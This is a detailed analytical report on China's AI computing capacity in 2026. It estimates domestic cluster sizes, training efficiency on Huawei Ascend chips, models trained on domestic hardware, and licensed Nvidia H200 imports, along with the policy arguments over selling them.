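These totals are for whole campuses. Epoch AI counts buildings as one campus if they share an owner and are within about 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network joins them. Horinger probably also serves many kinds of user. If Huawei has not linked the buildings, the largest possible cluster at Horinger is the roughly 40,000 H100e in the South zone building. According to SpaceX's filing, the first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 processors, or 278,000 H100e, about seven times as much.

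### The official count of 10,000-card clusters

China had 42 "10,000-card" clusters at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration. The label refers to a minimum size and doesn't specify the type of card. At exactly 10,000 cards each, the clusters would total 63,000 H100e if all the cards were H20s and 319,000 H100e if they were all 910Cs, or between 4% and 20% of the official AI capacity at that date.

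China Mobile's centre in the Horinger New Area, separate from Huawei's, has about 20,000 cards from several makers, Xinhua reports. Software manages them as one pool, but the total doesn't show how many can train one model together. The cards would provide 6,800 H100e if they were all 910Bs and 15,200 if they were all 910Cs.

Some clusters are built in several phases. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* reports that a "10,000-card" project in Shenzhen combines an earlier phase of 3,000 petaflops with a second of 11,000. Dividing the total by 10,000 gives 1,400 TFLOP/s per card, nearly twice the 16-bit speed of a 910C. Either the project has far more than 10,000 cards, or the petaflop total is for 8-bit arithmetic, in which case the cluster equals about 7,100 H100e instead of 14,200.

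A site's claimed power capacity can also overstate the size of its cluster. Tom's Hardware reports that the model developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Filling it with 910Cs would take about 660,000 chips, nearly three quarters of all those sold by March 2026, so most of the site is probably empty or waiting for newer chips. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab that it designed to grow beyond two gigawatts (Envision, 2026), but Epoch AI puts the part in operation at 118 megawatts and 48,000 H100e.

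### Claims of 100,000 cards

Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, announced in July 2026 that it had completed the country's first cluster of 100,000 domestic accelerators, according to 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026). English reports call it both Sugon 8000 and Dawning 8000. The cluster is in Zhengzhou, in central China, where the company already had 60,000 accelerators running in April, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

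The system is running, but the number of cards installed is less certain. *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), a People's Daily article republished by Alwihda Info, describes it as complete and in full use. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, call it "capable of supporting" more than 100,000 cards, which could be its maximum size rather than the number installed. These accounts all come from Sugon or state media.

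Sugon built the system as one network with central scheduling, and Wang and Ma report that more than 20 applications have run on all of it. But in its first week, the system handled an average of 150,000 jobs a day. If 100,000 cards were in full use, the average job took about 16 card-hours, which fits a machine that many users share for small tasks.

For training AI models, the useful size is closer to 10,000 cards. Li Bin, a senior vice president at Sugon, told 中国证券报 (2026) that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards and that engineering problems would make it hard to gain performance at that scale. Chinese developers had completed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, on about 10,000 of the system's cards. Li had an interest in promoting the system, so his account of its limits deserves more weight than the announcement.

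The cards are also much weaker than Huawei's. Sugon names Hygon as a chip supplier, and the Hygon accelerators in ChinaTalk's count average 0.17 H100e. At that rate, 100,000 cards provide about 17,000 H100e, a fifth of Horinger's total. Newer Hygon cards may be faster, and H100e does not measure the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific users need. But Li also said that the whole system could meet 5–10% of China's demand for AI-generated text. That is hard to reconcile with 17,000 H100e, which is less than 1% of official capacity.

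The other 100,000-card projects are plans or unfinished buildings. Sugon has begun developing a second system. Huawei is constructing another building at Horinger that reportedly has room for 100,000 cards, and Epoch AI expects it to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs in early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans a site for inference with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reports that the cloud provider JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads announced a 100,000-card cluster in September. That is four times as many cards as Moore Threads had sold by ChinaTalk's count. If the new cards matched the average speed of those earlier ones, the finished cluster would provide only about 15,000 H100e.

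## How well clusters of domestic chips train and run models

The figure of 81,000 H100e for Huawei's Horinger campus is based on the chips' full rated speed, which no cluster reaches when training a model. Well-tuned training on Huawei's chips has reached about a third of that speed. Chinese developers have still trained several large models from scratch on domestic chips, but with more chips, power and engineering than Nvidia's hardware would have required. The disadvantage is much smaller for running finished models.

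### From rated speed to useful work

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of a cluster's rated speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × rated speed per chip)

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. Many large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many parts, or experts, so the calculation includes only the parameters each token uses.

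Better software can raise this share a great deal. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. With publicly available settings, MFU was 11.67%. The institute's engineers raised it to 34.22% by dividing the model among the chips differently and rewriting slow programs.

The table applies both rates to a hypothetical training run of 10²⁵ operations on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, which have a combined rating of 6.16 EFLOPS at 16 bits. The last column gives the number of H100s that would do the same work at an assumed MFU of 40%.

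| MFU | Useful speed (EFLOPS) | Days to finish | H100s needed for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.67% | 0.72 | 161 | 1,800 |
| 34.22% | 2.11 | 55 | 5,300 |

The cluster counts as 6,200 H100e in both rows.

These times assume that nothing breaks. Because the chips in a training run work in step, one failed machine can stop thousands of others. Developers save the model at intervals and go back to the last saved version after a serious failure. For a large domestic cluster, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 40–75% of the elapsed time goes into productive training. On that assumption, the 55-day run would take 73 to 137 days.

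Communication accounts for much of the remaining loss. In the institute's profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, communication took 52.2% of the time the chips spent running programs. Memory caused further losses. The main matrix multiplication programs kept their arithmetic units busy more than 85% of the time, but the slowest program, which helps the model pick out relevant passages in a long text, used its arithmetic units about 9.5% of the time and spent most of the rest moving data.

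China Telecom's engineers found the same imbalance in the 910C. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the chip as strong at matrix arithmetic but weaker at other arithmetic and in memory speed. To suit the chip, the engineers gave their model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, because wide layers involve more matrix multiplication, and training throughput rose by about 10%.

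Small delays also slow a cluster more as it grows, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Hu and colleagues kept background tasks off the CPUs that feed work to the accelerators, which raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and 5–10% on 8,192.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the 8,192-chip SuperPoD

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them on its fastest network. The table compares its systems with Nvidia's current rack, using speeds from Epoch AI. These speeds are for data moving in one direction, whereas Nvidia advertises the sum of both.

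| System | Chips | Total H100e | Link speed per chip (GB/s) | Full speed between all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 163 | 900 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 292 | 400 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | about 4,100 | 1,000 | No |

CloudMatrix 384 spreads its 910Cs over 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. The network is non-blocking, meaning all 384 chips can send at full speed at once, wherever the data is going. Traffic to other CloudMatrix systems uses a separate network.

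Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will have 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every pair an equally direct link. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, direct links, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested.

The 1,000 GB/s is therefore how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach other chips more slowly. Suppose the links leaving a pod could carry only a quarter of what its chips can send. If every chip sent data to another pod at the same time, each would get 250 GB/s, less than in CloudMatrix 384. The real ratio is unknown because Huawei has not published the speed between distant pairs of chips or between two halves of the system.

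Bandwidth also drops at a boundary in Nvidia's system, but more sharply. A chip in the 72-chip rack can exchange data with the other 71 at 900 GB/s, but with chips in other racks at only 100 GB/s. The rack suits work that needs very heavy communication among a few dozen powerful chips.

Huawei's larger systems are better suited to mixtures of experts. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives the model more total memory and leaves each chip with fewer weights to read. The messages between experts are tiny, so how many messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. The Shenzhen profile supports this, with traffic between experts taking only 14.5% of communication time and combining partial results and updates across chips taking 48.4%.

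Developers can also arrange training so that little data crosses the slow links. Hu and colleagues split each copy of their model across chips within one SuperPoD and placed other copies in other SuperPoDs. The chips exchange weights frequently over the fast network within each SuperPoD and send only combined updates between SuperPoDs. On 1,024 accelerators, each training step took 31.8 seconds, compared with 36.4 seconds when groups of chips handled successive layers and waited for one another. Further software changes, tested separately, cut the step time to as little as 24.5 seconds.

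### Power per unit of work

In the earlier comparison, Nvidia's equivalent system had 2.6 times as much rated computing per watt as CloudMatrix 384, but the gap in useful work depends on the task. For inference, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Huawei's new Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300 rack, and that the older 910C uses about three times as much.

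That result is surprising, and it comes from a model made before the 950DT was due to ship. They also estimate that a B300 produces about three times as many tokens per second as a 950DT. The two chips can therefore use equal energy per token only if the 950DT draws about a third as much power, including its share of the system's power.

Training is less favourable to the Ascends because, by one estimate, a B300 does the work of eight to ten of them. If a 950DT does draw a third as much power as a B300, training would take about three times as much energy. For the 910C, rated power suggests roughly five to six times as much, since eight to ten chips draw 5,600–7,000 watts and one B300 draws 1,200.

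### CANN and CUDA

CUDA is the software that programs use to run on Nvidia's chips. It includes programming tools and libraries of kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. Common AI frameworks such as PyTorch use these libraries, so most developers never have to write a kernel. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which appeared more than a decade after CUDA. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often found it unstable and poorly documented. Huawei was sending engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help adapt their programs.

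The chips cause part of the difficulty. Earlier Ascend chips require programmers to organise work as single instructions applied to many numbers at once. CUDA lets them write code for one small task, and the chip runs thousands of copies in parallel. Huawei added support for the CUDA style to the 950 series, which should make CUDA programs easier to adapt.

Chinese developers could help improve CANN by using it, as American laboratories did with CUDA. Demanding users find slow kernels and faults, the chipmaker fixes them, and the next users start with better software. In one small example, the Shenzhen project, an AI agent rewrote 14 kernels, which then ran about twice as fast on average, with one running nearly 12 times as fast.

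Developers have to share their improvements for others to benefit. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepInfer contains solutions DeepSeek had already tested in real use. Huawei has also open-sourced many parts of CANN and contributed a plug-in to vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

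Epoch AI thinks this feedback loop is at an early stage and that CANN is still years behind CUDA. Nvidia's software is also improving, so Huawei has to improve faster to catch up. In one comparison, the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second per chip, depending on the inference software.

### Models trained from scratch

Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the strongest test of a domestic cluster because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 used Western chips.

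DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had more success training its own Pangu Ultra model, and reported about 30% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. This suggests that the chips could train large models, but that outside developers had trouble using them.

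The largest completed training run produced Meituan's LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token. According to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026), Meituan released the model on 30 June 2026 and said it had trained it on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists a training set of more than 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run comes to about 10²⁵ operations, the size of the run in the worked example.

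Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this took about 1.7 million accelerator-days (41 million accelerator-hours), or 33 days on 50,000 chips, assuming 30% MFU. The model card gives the total as "millions of accelerator-hours". This must mean tens of millions, because chips of the 910B's speed would have needed 7.4 million hours even at 100% MFU, and real training runs fall well short of that.

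The identity of the chips is less certain. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham took them for 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes of memory, because Meituan said each had less than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800. A complete 910C has 128 gigabytes. But *SLAI T-Rex* lists 64 gigabytes for each "910C NPU", so it evidently counts the two dies in each chip separately. If Meituan did the same, its chips could be 910Cs.

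If Meituan counted the same way, its 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 complete 910Cs. Its systems of up to 48 machines are consistent with this, since 48 machines with eight chips each would have 384 chips, the same number as CloudMatrix. Blablová and Rahman rate the 910B at half the speed of the 910C, so 50,000 910Bs would have the same computing power as 25,000 910Cs, about 19,000 H100e. For comparison, the first cluster at SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 278,000 H100e.

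Meituan says the LongCat-2.0 training run had no rollbacks to an earlier version and no unrecoverable jumps in the error rate. Outsiders cannot check this, and the company has not disclosed how long the run took, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) or how often machines failed. Still, the model exists, and the chips, memory and amount of computation Meituan reports are consistent with one another. Benchmarks place the model well below the leading ones, so the run is better evidence that domestic clusters can train at this scale than that they can do so efficiently.

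China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is the latest large model trained wholly on domestic chips. It has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, reported on 29 November that its weights were public. LongCat-2.0 has more than five times as many parameters, though Faisal calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open model trained entirely on China's domestic AI technology.

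Hu and colleagues say that the 285-billion-parameter model's pre-training used 8,192 "Ascend 910C cards", or about 6,200 H100e. If these cards are also single dies, they amount to only about 3,100 H100e. Their account is unusually detailed, though Huawei took part in the work and has an interest in a good result. Hu and colleagues are now training models with a trillion parameters on Ascend.

Other developers have also started to train models on domestic chips. ByteDance has completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on them, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists GLM-Image, an image generator from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), among the models trained on local chips. DeepSeek may try again with its V5 model, according to a Chinese press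 report based on industry sources and relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

### Post-training and inference

Post-training improves a model that has already learned from its main training data. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team led by Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which is harder than adjusting a small set. But it started from a finished model, so the announcement is not evidence of training from scratch.

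The amount of training data can differ greatly between runs. In one stability test, the Shenzhen institute trained a smaller DeepSeek model for 800 steps of at most about a million tokens each. LongCat-2.0's training set was about 40,000 times as large as the data used in that test.

DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips when it released a preview in April 2026, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used the chips for some of the training. That could mean post-training. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring possible answers, which places similar demands on chips to inference.

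Domestic chips compete best at inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 3.1–4.8 trillion tokens a day running V4-Pro, or 11–17 trillion running mostly the smaller V4-Flash. They estimate demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3–10 trillion tokens a day, so a fleet of that size could plausibly handle it.

DeepSeek's own operating data support the same conclusion. Chi and Xu report that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, DeepInfer began answering after a median of 277 milliseconds and generated 138 tokens a second for a single user. The short wait probably depends on reusing stored results for text the model has already processed. One Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT costing 250,000 yuan would earn back its purchase price in about 88 days of continuous use, not counting electricity, servers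 and staff.

### The leaked remarks of DeepSeek's founder

Liang Wenfeng's reported claim that 16,000 Huawei accelerators equal about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips comes from a leaked transcript of an investor meeting. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak of the confidential discussions. This suggests the meeting took place, but it doesn't confirm every figure in the transcript. Liang was also trying to raise money, which gave him a reason to present DeepSeek's hardware favourably.

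The ratio can still be tested without the transcript. The table compares the 950DT with the B300, using the chips' rated speeds and estimates from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

| Basis of comparison | Ascends per B300 | 16,000 Ascends equal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | 2 | 8,000 B300s |
| Rated 8-bit speed | 4.5 | 3,600 |
| Inference in practice | 3–5 | 3,200–5,300 |
| Large-scale training in practice | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

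Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference but too favourable for training. The figures in the inference and training rows are approximate because they come from a model rather than side-by-side tests of the two chips.

Numerical precision explains part of the training gap for the 910C. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support natively. For 8-bit training, a 910C therefore counts as about 0.38 of an H100, half its usual H100e value. If the 910C trains at 16 bits while a B300 trains at 8, the B300's rated speed is already six times as high. The 950 series does support 8-bit floating point. For inference, DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit integers.

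Slower training on domestic chips matters most for the largest models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of the 950DT chips would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) for a pre-training run on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The same number of B300s could theoretically finish in about five days. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, because developers first test designs and data on smaller versions.

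## Counting chips imported under licence

Domestic chips are weakest at training, which is a large part of why Chinese firms still want Nvidia's. By early 2026, Chinese firms had legally bought foreign accelerators totalling about 460,000 H100e, roughly half of what Chinese designers had sold. Licensed sales since then have probably added less than 100,000 H100e.

### Legal imports by generation

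Most of these chips needed no licence when they were sold, because they predated the controls or fell below the limits. The table shows ChinaTalk's count, which uses data from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Main period of sale | Number | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,400 | 0.32 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 | 0.19 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,200 | 0.32 |
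| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,400 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 | 0.15 |
| AMD MI308X | Late 2023 to early 2026 | 32,500 | 21,500 | 0.66 |
| Total | | 1.97 million | 463,000 | 0.24 |

The H20 accounts for 76% of the chips but only 48% of the computing power.

The rating for the MI308X looks too high. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20, but at 0.66 H100e it would have more than four times the H20's processing performance. That would be too much to sell in China without a licence. Counting the MI308X at the H20's rate would lower the total by about 17,000 H100e, or 4%.

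### Why this count is the firmest

ChinaTalk's 90% range for legal imports is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, so the top is 1.4 times the bottom. The same ratio is about 2 for domestic chips, 3 for computing that Chinese firms use abroad and 7 for smuggled chips.

Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that have to report their revenue, and they publish the speeds of their chips. For Huawei, analysts have to infer the number of chips and some of their speeds. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so analysts don't have to estimate what share of worldwide sales went there. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold it everywhere and analysts have to estimate China's share.

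The count probably misses some H20s, because ChinaTalk assumes that sales ended in April 2025. But it would take about 300,000 missing H20s to change the total by 10%. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, and the oldest A100s are now about six years old.

IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators for the first half of 2026 is hard to reconcile with this count, because almost no licensed H200s had arrived by then. IDC's figure may include workstation cards, H20s from earlier stock or smuggled chips, so adding it to the legal total could count some smuggled chips twice.

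### From the H20 halt to licences for the H200

The US government halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*. Chinese authorities then became the main obstacle by urging technology companies to stop using the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own users, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

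The US government also collects a 25% tariff on H200 chips bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the arrangement sends them through the United States, where they incur the tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

China's planning agency, the NDRC, had to approve each purchase even when the US had licensed the export. This requirement applies to private firms that the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres does not cover. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

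Deliveries started slowly. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which also reports that Beijing wanted most of each firm's allowance kept off the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

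On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia also left such sales out of its revenue forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, gave a partial explanation when he said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The US government had released its new rule on remote access two days before Kress spoke, and Congress was investigating smuggling. Nvidia also had little to gain from sending more chips while Beijing was holding up those already waiting in Hong Kong.

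Jensen Huang resigned days before the halt but was chief executive again when he testified to the Senate on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he left the decision on sales to Washington, writing that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. No report of renewed shipments had appeared by early December, so a current estimate should assume that the halt continues.

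### What the 879,868 approvals mean

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released US licensing records that companies normally expect to stay confidential. Sellers had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security had approved 26% of them, or 879,868 chips according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

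This count covers permissions granted. EconoTimes reports that the tables date from 11 May 2026 and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". The tables therefore do not include the first sizeable deliveries, which took place later.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
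| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These buyers account for 572,000 of the approved chips. At least 300,000 of the 879,868 chips approved in total are AMD's, so at most about 580,000 are Nvidia's. Counting the full total as H200s would overstate Nvidia's share by at least half.

Orders are an even weaker guide to supply. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that meets the export rules, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5–10% of what they requested. If each card matched an H20, the full order would equal about 450,000 H100e, but the expected deliveries only 23,000–45,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia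 can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relays a lower estimate.

### Estimating shipments from Nvidia's revenue

Kress told investors that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which allows a better estimate of deliveries. Dividing this figure by the price of a chip would give the number sold, but Nvidia does not publish its prices for Chinese buyers.

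Prices inside China set an upper limit on Nvidia's price, since they include dealers' margins and a scarcity premium. A university's purchase in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan ($64,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). A seller quoted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to about 250,000 yuan ($37,000) per chip, including its share of the server. Nvidia probably charged less for the chip, so $30,000 is a reasonable central assumption.

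| Assumed price per H200 | Basis | H200s sold in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Low assumption | 96,000 |
| $30,000 | Central assumption | 80,000 |
| $37,000 | Server price in late 2025, divided by eight | 65,000 |
| $64,000 | University purchase, October 2026 | 37,000 |

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 80,000 of them count as 80,000 H100e. The number would be lower if the $2.4 billion included networking equipment or complete servers. Judging by Kessler's testimony, sales before the quarter were negligible. Any sales between 25 October and the halt are unknown.

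Adding 80,000 brings legal imports to about 540,000 H100e. Fewer of these chips are on the mainland. If "several" companies means three to five, they received 30,000 to 50,000 H200s, which puts the mainland total at about 500,000 H100e. Neither figure includes AMD's MI325X, for which the records show approvals but no deliveries.

### The stock in Hong Kong

Reuters' sources say about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. So either most of the stock still belongs to Nvidia or the figure is too high.

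Nvidia's ownership is the more likely explanation, because Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The two figures probably cover many of the same chips, so adding them would count those chips twice. A stock of 600,000 is still surprisingly large, because it would be slightly more than all the Nvidia chips approved by May. Chips needed a licence to go to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. Either Washington granted more licences later or the sources rounded up.

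The table lists the stages in order, from permission to delivery. The last column counts every chip as one H100e and compares the total with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output (868,000 H100e).

| Stage | Chips | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' requests to the US government | 3.4 million | 390% |
| US approvals by May 2026 | 879,868 | 101% |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | 69% |
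| Possible total of Chinese import approvals | under 200,000 | under 23% |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October | about 80,000 | 9% |
| H200s reported on the mainland | 30,000–50,000 | 3–6% |

Nobody has published a count of installed H200s. Chips that arrived in August could be running by now, while those that arrived in late October may still lack servers and network equipment. Only the last two rows belong in an estimate of what China has acquired, and the last row is already included in the row above it.

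### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. On this view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing software for CUDA, while export restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

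The argument's claim about Huawei's sales does not fit the current numbers. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it would probably have sold its entire output in 2026 even if Nvidia had shipped every approved H200. Competition from Nvidia could lower Huawei's prices, and therefore its research budget, but would take few customers away until Huawei's supply catches up with demand.

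The software part is stronger, because Chinese developers did more work on domestic chips while Nvidia's were scarce. It is unclear how much of this work would have happened anyway, since Beijing was also pushing firms towards domestic chips.

Beijing's import policy also limits how far American sales could keep China dependent on Nvidia. If China admits 200,000 H200s and Huawei makes chips with the computing power of 868,000 H100s, Nvidia would supply only 19% of the combined computing power. And if firms use H200s only for training, they will still adapt their inference software to Chinese chips.

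### The case against selling

The Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

The council's arithmetic is correct. Three million H200s equal about 3 million H100e, or three and a half times Huawei's estimated output in 2026. The council's central case has Huawei making 2 million Ascend 950s in 2027, which equal about 1 million H100e, and its high case doubles that. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips with Chinese memory to provide just under 1 million H100e in 2028. All of these forecasts are well below 3 million H100e in a single year.

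The concern about quantity was also realistic, since sellers applied to export 3.4 million chips. But Washington approved only about a quarter of them, and by late October Nvidia seems to have sold less than 3% of the 3 million chips the council forecast. The forecast is a good guide to open sales, but not to the small number of sales that followed.

Even modest sales can matter for training, though. The council imagined four Chinese companies receiving 750,000 H200s each. The licences for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba allowed 75,000 each, which would still have nearly the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's whole Horinger campus. A company could complete a training run the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 in about a month with 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their rated speed. A US policy aimed at slowing Chinese training would therefore have to limit how many chips each buyer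 gets, as well as the national total.

Supporters of sales can reply that the United States would keep a large lead. If all 879,868 approved chips had been H200s, they would have equalled about 4% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Three million H200s would have equalled about 13%. The two sides disagree partly over whether to compare licensed sales with American supply or with Chinese supply. Sales on the approved scale would have been small next to American supply, but would have added roughly as much as China gets from Huawei.

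### Beijing's case for refusing

Beijing wants to reduce dependence on American technology and leave room for domestic chipmakers. In 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that this explained China's refusal of the H20, which it called "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. It reasoned that any American accelerators would help firms so short of computing power.

Later events weaken that reading. Washington offered the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, and Beijing still withheld approval for large imports. A government that only wanted a better offer had good reason to accept this one, although Chinese officials could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

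If China admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they would add about 23% to its official AI capacity of September 2026. Keeping them out does little to increase Huawei's sales today, because Huawei already sells everything it makes. The price of an H200 server has tripled, which shows that buyers do not regard domestic chips as a full substitute.

In return, Beijing gets some protection against the next American reversal. Washington stopped H20 sales, then allowed them again within three months, and the H200 went from banned to licensed to withdrawn in less than a year. A company that had planned its 2027 data centres around H200s would now have to redesign them. Such reversals give Chinese firms a practical reason to keep adapting their software to domestic chips, even while Nvidia's remain better.

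Allowing limited imports for training fits both concerns, because a foreign chip replaces more domestic ones in training than in inference. If Beijing had admitted the full 200,000, China would have gained about 200,000 H100e for the work where its own chips are weakest, and left the larger and faster-growing inference market to Chinese suppliers. Because of Nvidia's halt, most of those chips may never arrive.

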